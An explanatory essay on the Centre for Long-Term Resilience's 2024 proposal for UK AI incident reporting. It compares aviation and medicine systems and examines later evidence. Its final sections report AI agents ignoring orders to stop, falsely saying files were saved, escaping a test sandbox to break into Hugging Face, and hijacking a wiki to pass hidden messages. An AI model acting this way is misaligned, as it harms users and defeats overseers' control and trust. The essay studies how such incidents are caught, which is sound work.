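# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal for a UK AI incident reporting regime

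## What is AI incident reporting, and what did the UK have in June 2024?

AI incident reporting means collecting and investigating reports of harm from artificial intelligence systems to prevent it from happening again. Aviation and medicine have had such systems for decades. On 26 June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published Tommy Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper on why the UK needed an incident reporting system for AI. Shaffer Shane asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, to start with three steps: report incidents in the government's own AI, find out where the worst gaps were, and build a team that could respond.

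### Incidents, near misses and regimes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most writers on the subject would accept roughly these definitions, but they disagree about borderline cases, and how those cases are classified determines what has to be reported.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the version that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published the month before CLTR's paper. For them an incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

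- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition is broad. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, and deliberate misuse as use. Training a model on copyrighted material could be an incident even before anyone uses the model. Perset and Aranda classify incidents that cause death or comparable harm as "serious", and they allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. They call an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", and include near misses in that category.

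Unlike Perset and Aranda, Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If an AI tool in a hospital recommends a fatal dose and a nurse catches it, Wei and Heim would call that an incident, while Perset and Aranda would call it a hazard. Wei and Heim add that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, so a count of "AI incidents" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

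An incident reporting regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine who reports which incidents, to whom, and what happens next. Wei and Heim break its design into seven choices, which are what the system is for, who sends and receives the reports, whether it covers safety, rights or security, how close to harm an event must come, whether the law compels reporting, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient does afterwards. The system's purpose shapes much of the rest of its design. A system can help an industry learn from its failures or hold somebody to account for them, but people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both.

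### Aviation

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, collects reports of "occurrences". Its leaflet for private and light aircraft pilots, *Occurrence Reporting for General Aviation* (2023), defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. This definition includes near misses. For example, the leaflet lists a near collision that forces a pilot into an emergency manoeuvre among the events that pilots must report.

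*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU, places a duty to report occurrences on pilots, people who design, build and maintain aircraft, air traffic staff, airport safety managers and ground crews, including those who fuel and de-ice the planes. They must report within 72 hours of learning of an occurrence, normally to their own organisation, which then has up to 72 hours to tell the CAA. The CAA advises anyone unsure whether an event meets the legal threshold to send a voluntary report through the same portal.

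The CAA reviews the reports, looks for trends and decides whether to follow up. Two cases in the leaflet show how lessons spread. In the first, engineers on an annual inspection found cracks in an undercarriage bracket. The company that managed the aircraft's maintenance filed a report, and the CAA contacted every registered owner of that aircraft type and then published a safety notice. In the second, pilots at a grass airfield kept straying onto the runway without realising it. A single report would not have meant much, but a significant number led the CAA to work with the airfield on new signs and markings. No more reports of the problem have come in since.

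Many of these reports are from people admitting their own mistakes, so the system needs rules about blame. Under the principle of "just culture", the CAA does not punish people for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, though it may send them for retraining. Gross negligence and wilful violations still bring penalties and, in extreme cases, prosecution. The CAA may not release occurrence reports to the press or the public, even in response to a freedom of information request.

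Accidents and "serious incidents" (events in which an accident was highly probable) also go to a separate body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). AAIB's *About us* describes an independent unit within the Department for Transport, with origins in 1915, whose inspectors establish circumstances and causes without attributing blame. It does not regulate anyone, but it makes safety recommendations to whoever is best placed to fix the problem. According to AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), the recipient need not act on a recommendation, but must by law reply within 90 days and say what it will do and when, or why it will do nothing. The AAIB then has 60 days to judge whether the reply is adequate, and it publishes the recommendation, the reply and its judgement. Its 31 recommendations after the 1985 Manchester accident led to fire-retardant cabin materials and changes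 in access to emergency exits.

### Medicine

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's reporting system for medicines and medical devices, which dates from 1964. Almost anybody can report, including doctors, pharmacists, nurses and, since 2005, patients. Patients sent in 23% of reports in 2022, excluding those about Covid vaccines. In *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’*, Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, puts the total at around 60,000 reports in an average year.

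The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* explains that reporters need only suspect that a drug caused the reaction. The agency's doctors, pharmacists and scientists then work out whether the reports amount to a "safety signal" or describe something that would have happened anyway. Cave gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A small number of patients taking it reported calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal. The MHRA investigated further and added a new warning to the drug's product information. Some 450 medication safety officers and 300 device safety officers in hospital trusts also send reports to the agency and receive its alerts.

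The process for medical devices is a little different because the manufacturer does much of the investigating. The MHRA passes each report to the company, which must investigate and respond formally if the incident meets the legal criteria, and can recall the product. NHS guidance asks for reports of near misses here too, where nobody came to harm but a repeat might kill or seriously injure someone.

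According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, manufacturers must report incidents but healthcare organisations have no legal obligation to. The MHRA had looked at countries that compel health professionals to report and found limited evidence that compulsion made safety signals easier to detect. Aviation relies much more on legal duty, so the two fields do not suggest one obvious design for AI.

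The Yellow Card scheme also already covers some AI. MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* includes software, apps and artificial intelligence among the medical devices the scheme covers, so a doctor who finds a faulty diagnostic tool can report it. The scheme probably does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice but is not sold as a medical device.

### Who watched AI in the UK

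That boundary followed from how the UK had chosen to regulate AI. The country had no general AI law and no AI regulator. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the policy in force when CLTR's paper came out, instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government called this approach "context-based", and it avoided blanket rules for a technology with very different uses. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banking. The principles had no statutory force. DSIT asked 14 regulators to publish their plans by the end of April 2024.

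General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. The same model can draft legal letters and tutor children, and no regulator was responsible for the model itself. DSIT recognised this problem and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable systems, but said it would legislate only when it was confident that doing so was right. Until then, it relied on voluntary measures.

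Three arrangements in or around DSIT might have been expected to notice when AI went wrong.

The first was the department's central function, a team whose job was to monitor AI risks across the economy, coordinate regulators and look for gaps between their remits. It included the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF). Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that DSIT had set CAIRF up in autumn 2023 and that one of its main tasks was to maintain the government's AI Risk Register, a list of individual risks to national security, the economy and society. A log of incidents that have happened is one of the better ways to check whether such a register is right, but neither CAIRF nor the rest of the central function had a reporting channel to supply one.

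The AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute and moved to the Cabinet Office, tested advanced models. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: to evaluate such models, to carry out safety research and to help information flow between companies, governments and the public. It was not a regulator, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its testing measured what a model could do, often before public release, while incident reports describe what happens afterwards in schools, offices and homes. DSIT planned that some evaluations of AI's effects on society might draw on incident reporting, and it listed a process for academics and the public to report harms as something AISI could support. However, nobody had yet been assigned to supply incident reports to AISI.

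The last of the three, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), dealt with the government's own systems. It is a template in which public bodies describe what algorithmic tools they use, how and why. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to complete it, and a month later, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), it launched a new online repository for the records. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so about six existed when CLTR was writing. The records described tools rather than their failures. The standard had no framework for incidents, so Shaffer Shane proposed adding one.

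### CLTR and the 2024 election

CLTR describes its mission as transforming global resilience to extreme risks, and it pursues this mostly by advising governments. The Guardian, which covered the paper, named Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, as CLTR's main funder. Shaffer Shane had also written for CLTR on AI and disinformation. The think tank had raised incident reporting before devoting a paper to it in 2024. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, included among its nine recommendations that policymakers systematically collect and share incident analysis.

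CLTR published its report eight days before the general election of 4 July, and Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring* (2024) reported that CLTR had the next government in mind. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May, the UK, nine other countries and the EU had agreed to cooperate on AI safety, including on monitoring AI harms and incidents. The agreement was a statement of intent and did not require companies to report anything. Labour's manifesto pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This went further than the Conservative government had been willing to go, but it left open whether those companies would have to report harm caused by their systems.

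## What did the report argue, and what did it ask DSIT to do?

In the executive summary of CLTR's paper, Shaffer Shane argued that the government should learn about new kinds of AI harm through a proper reporting process and not from the news. Shaffer Shane asked DSIT to take three preparatory steps, none of which would impose a legal duty on AI companies.

### Three uses for incident reports

One proposed use of incident reports was to give the government feedback on AI regulation. Each UK regulator decides its own approach to AI, so central government has no single rule whose effects it can check. Reports from schools, hospitals and offices would show where AI was causing harm despite the regulators' decisions, and the government could then change how it regulates or deploys AI.

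Reports would also help officials coordinate a fast response to a major incident and then investigate its root causes for lessons that apply in other sectors. The two tasks need different information, since a response may have to start within hours and an investigation can take months. Wei and Heim suggest that, for the most severe incidents, organisations be required to send a short report soon after discovery and amend it as they learn more.

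The remaining use Shaffer Shane proposed for incident reports was early warning. A series of small failures might point to larger harm, and AISI and CAIRF could include that evidence in their risk assessments. Reports of events in which nobody was harmed may be the most useful for this, because such events are much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Shaffer Shane's executive summary does not mention near misses.

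Shaffer Shane also cited a broad consensus in favour of incident reporting among experts, the EU and the US and Chinese governments. There was less agreement on how to put it into practice. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China required companies to report illegal content to the government, while the EU's AI Act covered serious incidents affecting safety or rights. Members of the US Congress had made several proposals, but none had become law.

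### The incidents DSIT would miss

Shaffer Shane accepted that some regulators would collect some reports, but thought these unlikely to capture new harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. DSIT would lack a view of at least four kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable foundation models (large models on which other companies build products), such as discrimination, or AI agents acting against people's intentions
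- failures in the government's own AI, which could wrongly stop someone's benefits, cause a miscarriage of justice or mismark a student's exam
- misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or work on a biological weapon, where the authorities may need to act urgently
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves

This trust in companions could lead to abuse, manipulation, radicalisation or bad advice. Shaffer Shane cited a 2023 case in which an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life.

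Different kinds of AI incident leave evidence with different people. A department can find out from its own records whose payments its software stopped. An AI developer is more likely to have logs of misuse, and a user or their family may be the only people who know what a companion app said. Wei and Heim therefore recommend taking reports from several groups. They model this on pesticide reporting in the US, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute.

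Some of the harm from AI companions may never become an "incident". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. An official reporting system would have this problem, as would a database of news stories.

### The figure of 10,000 incidents

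Shaffer Shane argued that AI fails often, writing that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The number comes from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically searches the news and counts events that its software links to problems with AI. Many of those events were not what most readers would call incidents.

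The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes how the monitor worked until November 2024. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processed over 150,000 English-language articles a day. Its software identified the people, companies and products named in a sentence and estimated, for each pair of them, the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. In a report of a fatal crash, for example, the pair might be Tesla and its Autopilot software.

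The definitions were loose. An incident could be actual harm, potential harm or just a deviation from expected performance. "AI" included any system that took over part of a decision from a person, even a simple statistical credit score. One of the monitor's severity categories was for dangers that had not materialised, so the OECD was counting more than "safety incidents in deployed AI systems".

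The software also made mistakes. In testing, it found 90% of the real incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were real. The test set had 245 incidents and only 94 examples that resembled incidents but were not. The published rates imply that the software wrongly flagged about 27 of those 94. Real news has far more ordinary AI stories than incidents, so false alarms may have made up much more than 11% of the monitor's entries. The software was worse at identifying the type of harm, where it scored 57%.

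The OECD has since switched to large language models and now labels incidents and hazards separately. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so over a third of the entries involved no actual harm. By mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,000 entries. The latest included the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile, a US Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs, and two very similar stories about smart glasses and cheating in South Korean exams.

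Duplicates like these occur because the system adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat anything published later as a separate event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A lawsuit or a long feature about an old case can therefore raise the count. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

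The monitor also misses many cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the US in 2025, using OpenAI's figures for its own models and assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The estimate is rough, but it is so far above three that the monitor clearly cannot measure this kind of harm. A case reaches the database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and gets it into the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on tracking deceptive behaviour by AI systems, points out that news outlets are less likely to cover technical failures in which nobody dies.

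A rising count also would not prove that AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations with harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The share with harmful responses therefore fell from about 60% to about a third, even though the total rose.

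The figure of 10,000 shows that journalists were regularly reporting problems with AI, but not how many people AI harmed, how badly, or whether the risk was growing. In a way this supports Shaffer Shane's argument, because a government that relies on the news has little better evidence.

### The three recommendations

Shaffer Shane first asked for a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, and called this "low-hanging fruit". One simple way to do this would be to add an incident framework to the ATRS, so that each report would appear alongside the tool's existing record. The reports might go directly to a government body, and possibly to the public.

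The government could start on this without a new law, since it would be instructing its own departments. But few tools had an ATRS record yet, so many would have had no record to attach a report to. Officials might also be less frank if their reports were published, whereas aviation reports stay confidential.

Next, the report asked DSIT to commission regulators and consult experts to confirm where the most concerning gaps were. Regulators could tell DSIT what they already collected and what fell outside their remits, while outside experts might know of harms that nobody was recording. DSIT would also find out who needed to take part in a reporting regime and what would persuade them to join. Persuading them can be hard. The US railway regulator set up a confidential reporting system modelled on a successful one in aviation, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies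 joined.

Finally, Shaffer Shane wanted DSIT to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot AI incident database. The team doing this work could be part of the central function. It would start with the most urgent gap that regulators and experts had identified, and could eventually collect all the incident reports that UK regulators received.

Investigating incidents would probably be the hardest part of this. Wei and Heim note that researchers have not agreed on how to classify or investigate AI incidents, and that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. A DSIT team with no power to demand this information would depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

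### An illustration: stopped benefit payments

The following case is invented, and so are details such as the contents of the report, which Shaffer Shane's summary leaves to DSIT.

Suppose a department uses software to check benefit claims for signs of fraud. After an update, the software starts treating a recent change of address as suspicious and stops payments to 600 people. Many of them have just moved into temporary housing. Calls to the helpline go up, and a caseworker traces the problem to the update.

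The department restores the payments and files an incident report with the tool's ATRS record. The report covers what the software did and when, how many people lost money, and how staff found out. The DSIT team enters it in the pilot database and checks whether any other public body uses the same software. Two councils do, so DSIT warns them that day.

The investigation takes longer. It finds that the supplier had tested the update only on people with stable addresses, and that no official had to approve a decision to stop a payment. The supplier can fix its tests, but the lesson about approval applies to any public body that lets software cut off somebody's income, so DSIT sends it to all of them. CAIRF uses the case to check its risk register.

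Suppose that one of the 600, in distress over the missing money, turns to a general-purpose chatbot, which encourages her to harm herself. No department runs the chatbot, so nobody files a report through the ATRS. The case probably also falls outside the Yellow Card scheme and every regulator's remit.

Her family might complain to the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. The company would then know about the case but would have no duty under CLTR's proposal to tell DSIT. DSIT would learn of it only if the company volunteered the information or a journalist found the story.

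The other two recommendations might have caught such cases eventually. Regulators and experts could have told DSIT that chatbots were the most urgent gap, and the pilot database could have started with them. But to get the reports, DSIT would still need to let the public report directly, persuade companies to report voluntarily, or ask Parliament to require them to.

### What the proposal settled and what it left open

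Wei and Heim's seven design choices make a useful checklist for the proposal.

| Design choice | What Shaffer Shane proposed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: learning or accountability | Mainly learning, with some accountability for public bodies | Whether anyone could use a report to punish the organisation that sent it |
| Who sends and receives reports | Public bodies first and perhaps regulators later, with DSIT as the likely recipient | Whether developers, other businesses and the public would report |
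| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, including misuse | Whether to include attacks on AI systems themselves |
| How close to harm an event must come | Actual harm, detected misuse and early warnings | Whether to include near misses, and how serious an event must be |
| Voluntary or mandatory | A system for government to report its own incidents | Whether departments or companies would have a legal duty |
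| Who learns the reporter's name | Nothing | Whether reports would be open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens after a report | Investigation, response, shared lessons and possibly publication | What powers DSIT would have to obtain information or order changes |

DSIT was a reasonable choice of recipient for a system meant for learning. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems run by agencies without regulatory powers are usually non-punitive, and that people may trust them more for that reason. NASA, which has no authority over airlines, runs the main confidential reporting system in US aviation, and that system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. DSIT would find it harder to offer similar protection if its database also took in reports from regulators that can fine companies.

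DSIT would have needed a reporting threshold as soon as it opened the database. If the threshold is too low, the team cannot keep up with the reports, and if it is vague, organisations can find reasons not to report. Wei and Heim cite data protection law in some US states, which did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

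The most important question the report left open was whether to compel developers to report. Three months earlier, Dixon and Frase (2024) had proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in the US in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Wei and Heim also think mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together, with mandatory reports for the most severe harm and voluntary ones for near misses and smaller problems. It made sense for DSIT to find out what was missing before deciding whom to compel, but until it required reports, the government would have no assured access to what developers knew about misuse and misbehaving agents. CLTR asked for more in a later report on AI emergencies. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, that report called for requirements that would help the government anticipate threats, and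 strong legal powers to direct AI companies during an acute incident.

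## Do the objections hold, and what does later evidence show?

CLTR's paper was well received in 2024, with some doubts about the details. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy and AI governance officer at the IT company Wipro, backed it in *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, an article from the trade publisher Foundry. Bartoletti expected analysis of incidents to inform regulation and help companies govern their own AI. Other commentators thought existing laws already met part of the need, or that each industry should have its own system, and some worried about the burden on companies.

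### Existing laws and separate industries

Crystal Morin, a strategist at the cyber security company Sysdig, argued in the same article that security incidents involving AI did not need their own reporting rules, because comprehensive rules such as NIS2 already existed. NIS2 is an EU directive that requires operators of essential services, among others, to report significant cyber incidents. The EU adopted it after the UK had left, so British operators still worked under older rules. The government later set out to update those rules with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

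Morin has a point about security incidents. If thieves break into a company's servers and steal an AI model, a cyber regulator can handle the report much as it would a report of any other data theft. But most of the incidents that worried Shaffer Shane involve no break-in. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or software that wrongly stops people's benefits may run on secure servers.

Nayan Jain, head of AI at the digital studio ustwo, wanted each industry to govern its own AI products because industries have different needs. This is close to what the UK was already doing, and it makes sense for the details of an incident report, since a hospital, unlike a bank, needs to record a patient's condition.

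Dixon and Frase, in their paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that separate rules for each field would probably produce data too inconsistent to combine. They had seen this in US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and left analysts with records they could not compare. If a general-purpose model started inventing figures after an update, a hospital might log a mistake in a discharge letter and a bank might log bad advice to a customer, and neither regulator would have any reason to suspect the model.

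Dixon and Frase proposed that a central authority set minimum requirements for every report and let each agency adapt them to its field. That would meet most of Jain's requests. It would also fit CLTR's plan for a DSIT database that might eventually collect reports from all the regulators.

### The burden on companies

Veera Siivonen, a partner at the AI governance company Saidot, wanted guardrails that left industry room to experiment. In The Digital Insider's *Think tank calls for AI incident reporting system*, Siivonen also called a central reporting system a "laudable first step", with many more to take. Ekaterina Almasque, of the venture capital firm OpenOcean, thought the proposal made sense because investors want stable rules. But in Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, Almasque warned that AI's spread into every sector would make each incident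 harder to track and could create too much bureaucracy for everyone.

CLTR's first steps would have placed very little burden on companies, because government departments would have done the initial reporting. The objection is stronger against a later stage in which businesses had to report too. In a US debate about a federal database, the policy analyst Adam Thierer similarly argued for concentrating on critical incidents, and added that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that a company that learned from reported incidents would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. Both may be right, because the same record could protect a careful company and count against one that ignored a warning.

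### Employees who report

Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong, but Will Burrows, a partner at Bloomsbury Square Employment Law, pointed out that CLTR's proposal might leave them open to retaliation. As he described UK law in 2024, employees were protected if they told their employer that its AI was breaking the law or endangering health and safety, but might not be if they went to DSIT first. Burrows thought the law would have to change, and advised companies to set up formal internal procedures for reporting AI incidents.

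The gap would matter little when departments reported on their own tools, since officials would be doing what their employer had asked, but it would matter a lot if DSIT wanted to hear from an engineer at an AI company whose managers had decided not to report an incident. California addressed this problem in SB 53, the 2025 law that also introduced a duty to report AI incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches of the rules.

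### Can a database catch what the news misses?

In their 2026 study, *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and two CLTR colleagues used posts on the social network X to try to find AI incidents without relying on journalists, companies or whistleblowers. AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the prototype and the write-up.

"Scheming" here means an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers do not want. Most of the evidence for it came from laboratory experiments, which critics had called contrived. The team also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which might be covert or unwanted but not both, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

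They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found about 3.4 million. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the posts and screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Only 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

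In one of them, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding assistant twice told its user that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data. No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the library's volunteer maintainer turned the code down, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

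The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, had only a small fraction of these cases, so the method finds cases that the news misses. It also needs no legal powers or help from AI companies. The team thought that signals might reach an emergency team within minutes, whereas reports under the EU's AI Act can take two to 15 days.

The count of 698 is less reliable than it looks. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a score for cases where scheming seemed more likely than an ordinary mistake but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. The team tested the scoring on 52 posts and found that Claude agreed with the human reviewers slightly more (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.70). But 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors, which matter because fewer than 1 in 200 posts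 passed. If Claude wrongly passed one post in every thousand, those errors would account for about a fifth of the 895 posts that passed.

Even an authentic transcript can be hard to interpret. One agent wiped a user's entire drive after being told to clear a cache. This looks much more like a misunderstanding than scheming, though it could be either. The team acknowledged that ordinary incompetence could explain many of the most harmful cases.

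### Why did the count rise?

The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. They compared this with two measures of how much people were talking about the subject. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Greater attention therefore explains part of the increase, but dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves nearly a threefold rise in incidents per screened post. Some of the remaining rise may have come from people getting better at documenting what they saw. A user who complained in October might have known by March to attach a screenshot, which would have raised the post's score.

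Increased use of agents is harder to rule out. During those five months, companies released several popular models for agents, and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw appeared. A fivefold rise in the number of tasks people gave agents would be enough to explain the increase. The team had no figures for this, so they could not calculate a rate per task, and they said they could not tell whether models had become more inclined to scheme.

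Fake or exaggerated posts could have inflated the total. They could explain the increase only if they had become a larger share of the posts that passed, which is possible if stories about rogue agents had started to attract an audience. The scoring prompt penalised jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but the team looked into the background of only some incidents. The team compared its data to the Yellow Card scheme, in which individual reports may also be wrong, but the MHRA has staff who check those reports. A similar team at DSIT could have checked these posts.

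X is also a poor place to look for some of the harms described in CLTR's original paper. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents probably dominate the sample. Someone whose benefits stop because of a faulty algorithm is unlikely to post a transcript, since they never had a conversation with it. The public also seldom sees what happens when companies test unreleased models.

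### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face gave the first public account on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

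OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. That account reported that an internal team had seen agents using the internet against the rules in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood what was happening. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June had not stopped the testing either.

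This is a good test of Morin's argument because it was clearly a cyber incident. Hugging Face could report the break-in like any other victim, but not whose agents were responsible or why they had done it, which other AI developers and governments most needed to know.

### Why California required no report

SB 53 requires large AI developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cyber security incident at an AI company.

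In the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how such a serious event could fall outside mandatory reporting. The law has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the most severe of these involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

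Each part of this is debatable. The agents escaped their restrictions, but that is not necessarily deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treated the whole episode as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena were less sure, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to show because the damage was limited. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way.

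The definition is also circular, because under the law officials are entitled to a report only if a model deceived someone, but they may need an investigation to find out whether it did. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and safety failures even when nobody has been hurt. They would keep most of these reports short and allow more time for all but the most urgent, which partly addresses Almasque's worry about red tape.

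OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI's proposal covered conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover a model that escapes and does something else.

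### What reached the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for cyber security breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's exemption for testing before release probably puts the case outside its reporting rules.

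A separate OpenAI incident did lead to a formal report. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, a European Commission spokesperson said a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that a duty to report is of little use if the company does not notice the incident.

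The Commission has also been able to demand information from companies since its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Anthropic received one because its model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the research exemption protected the companies.

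### Who investigates?

OpenAI allowed two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Both published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first signs of trouble had appeared in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Such limits would make it hard for an outside investigator to explain why an incident happened.

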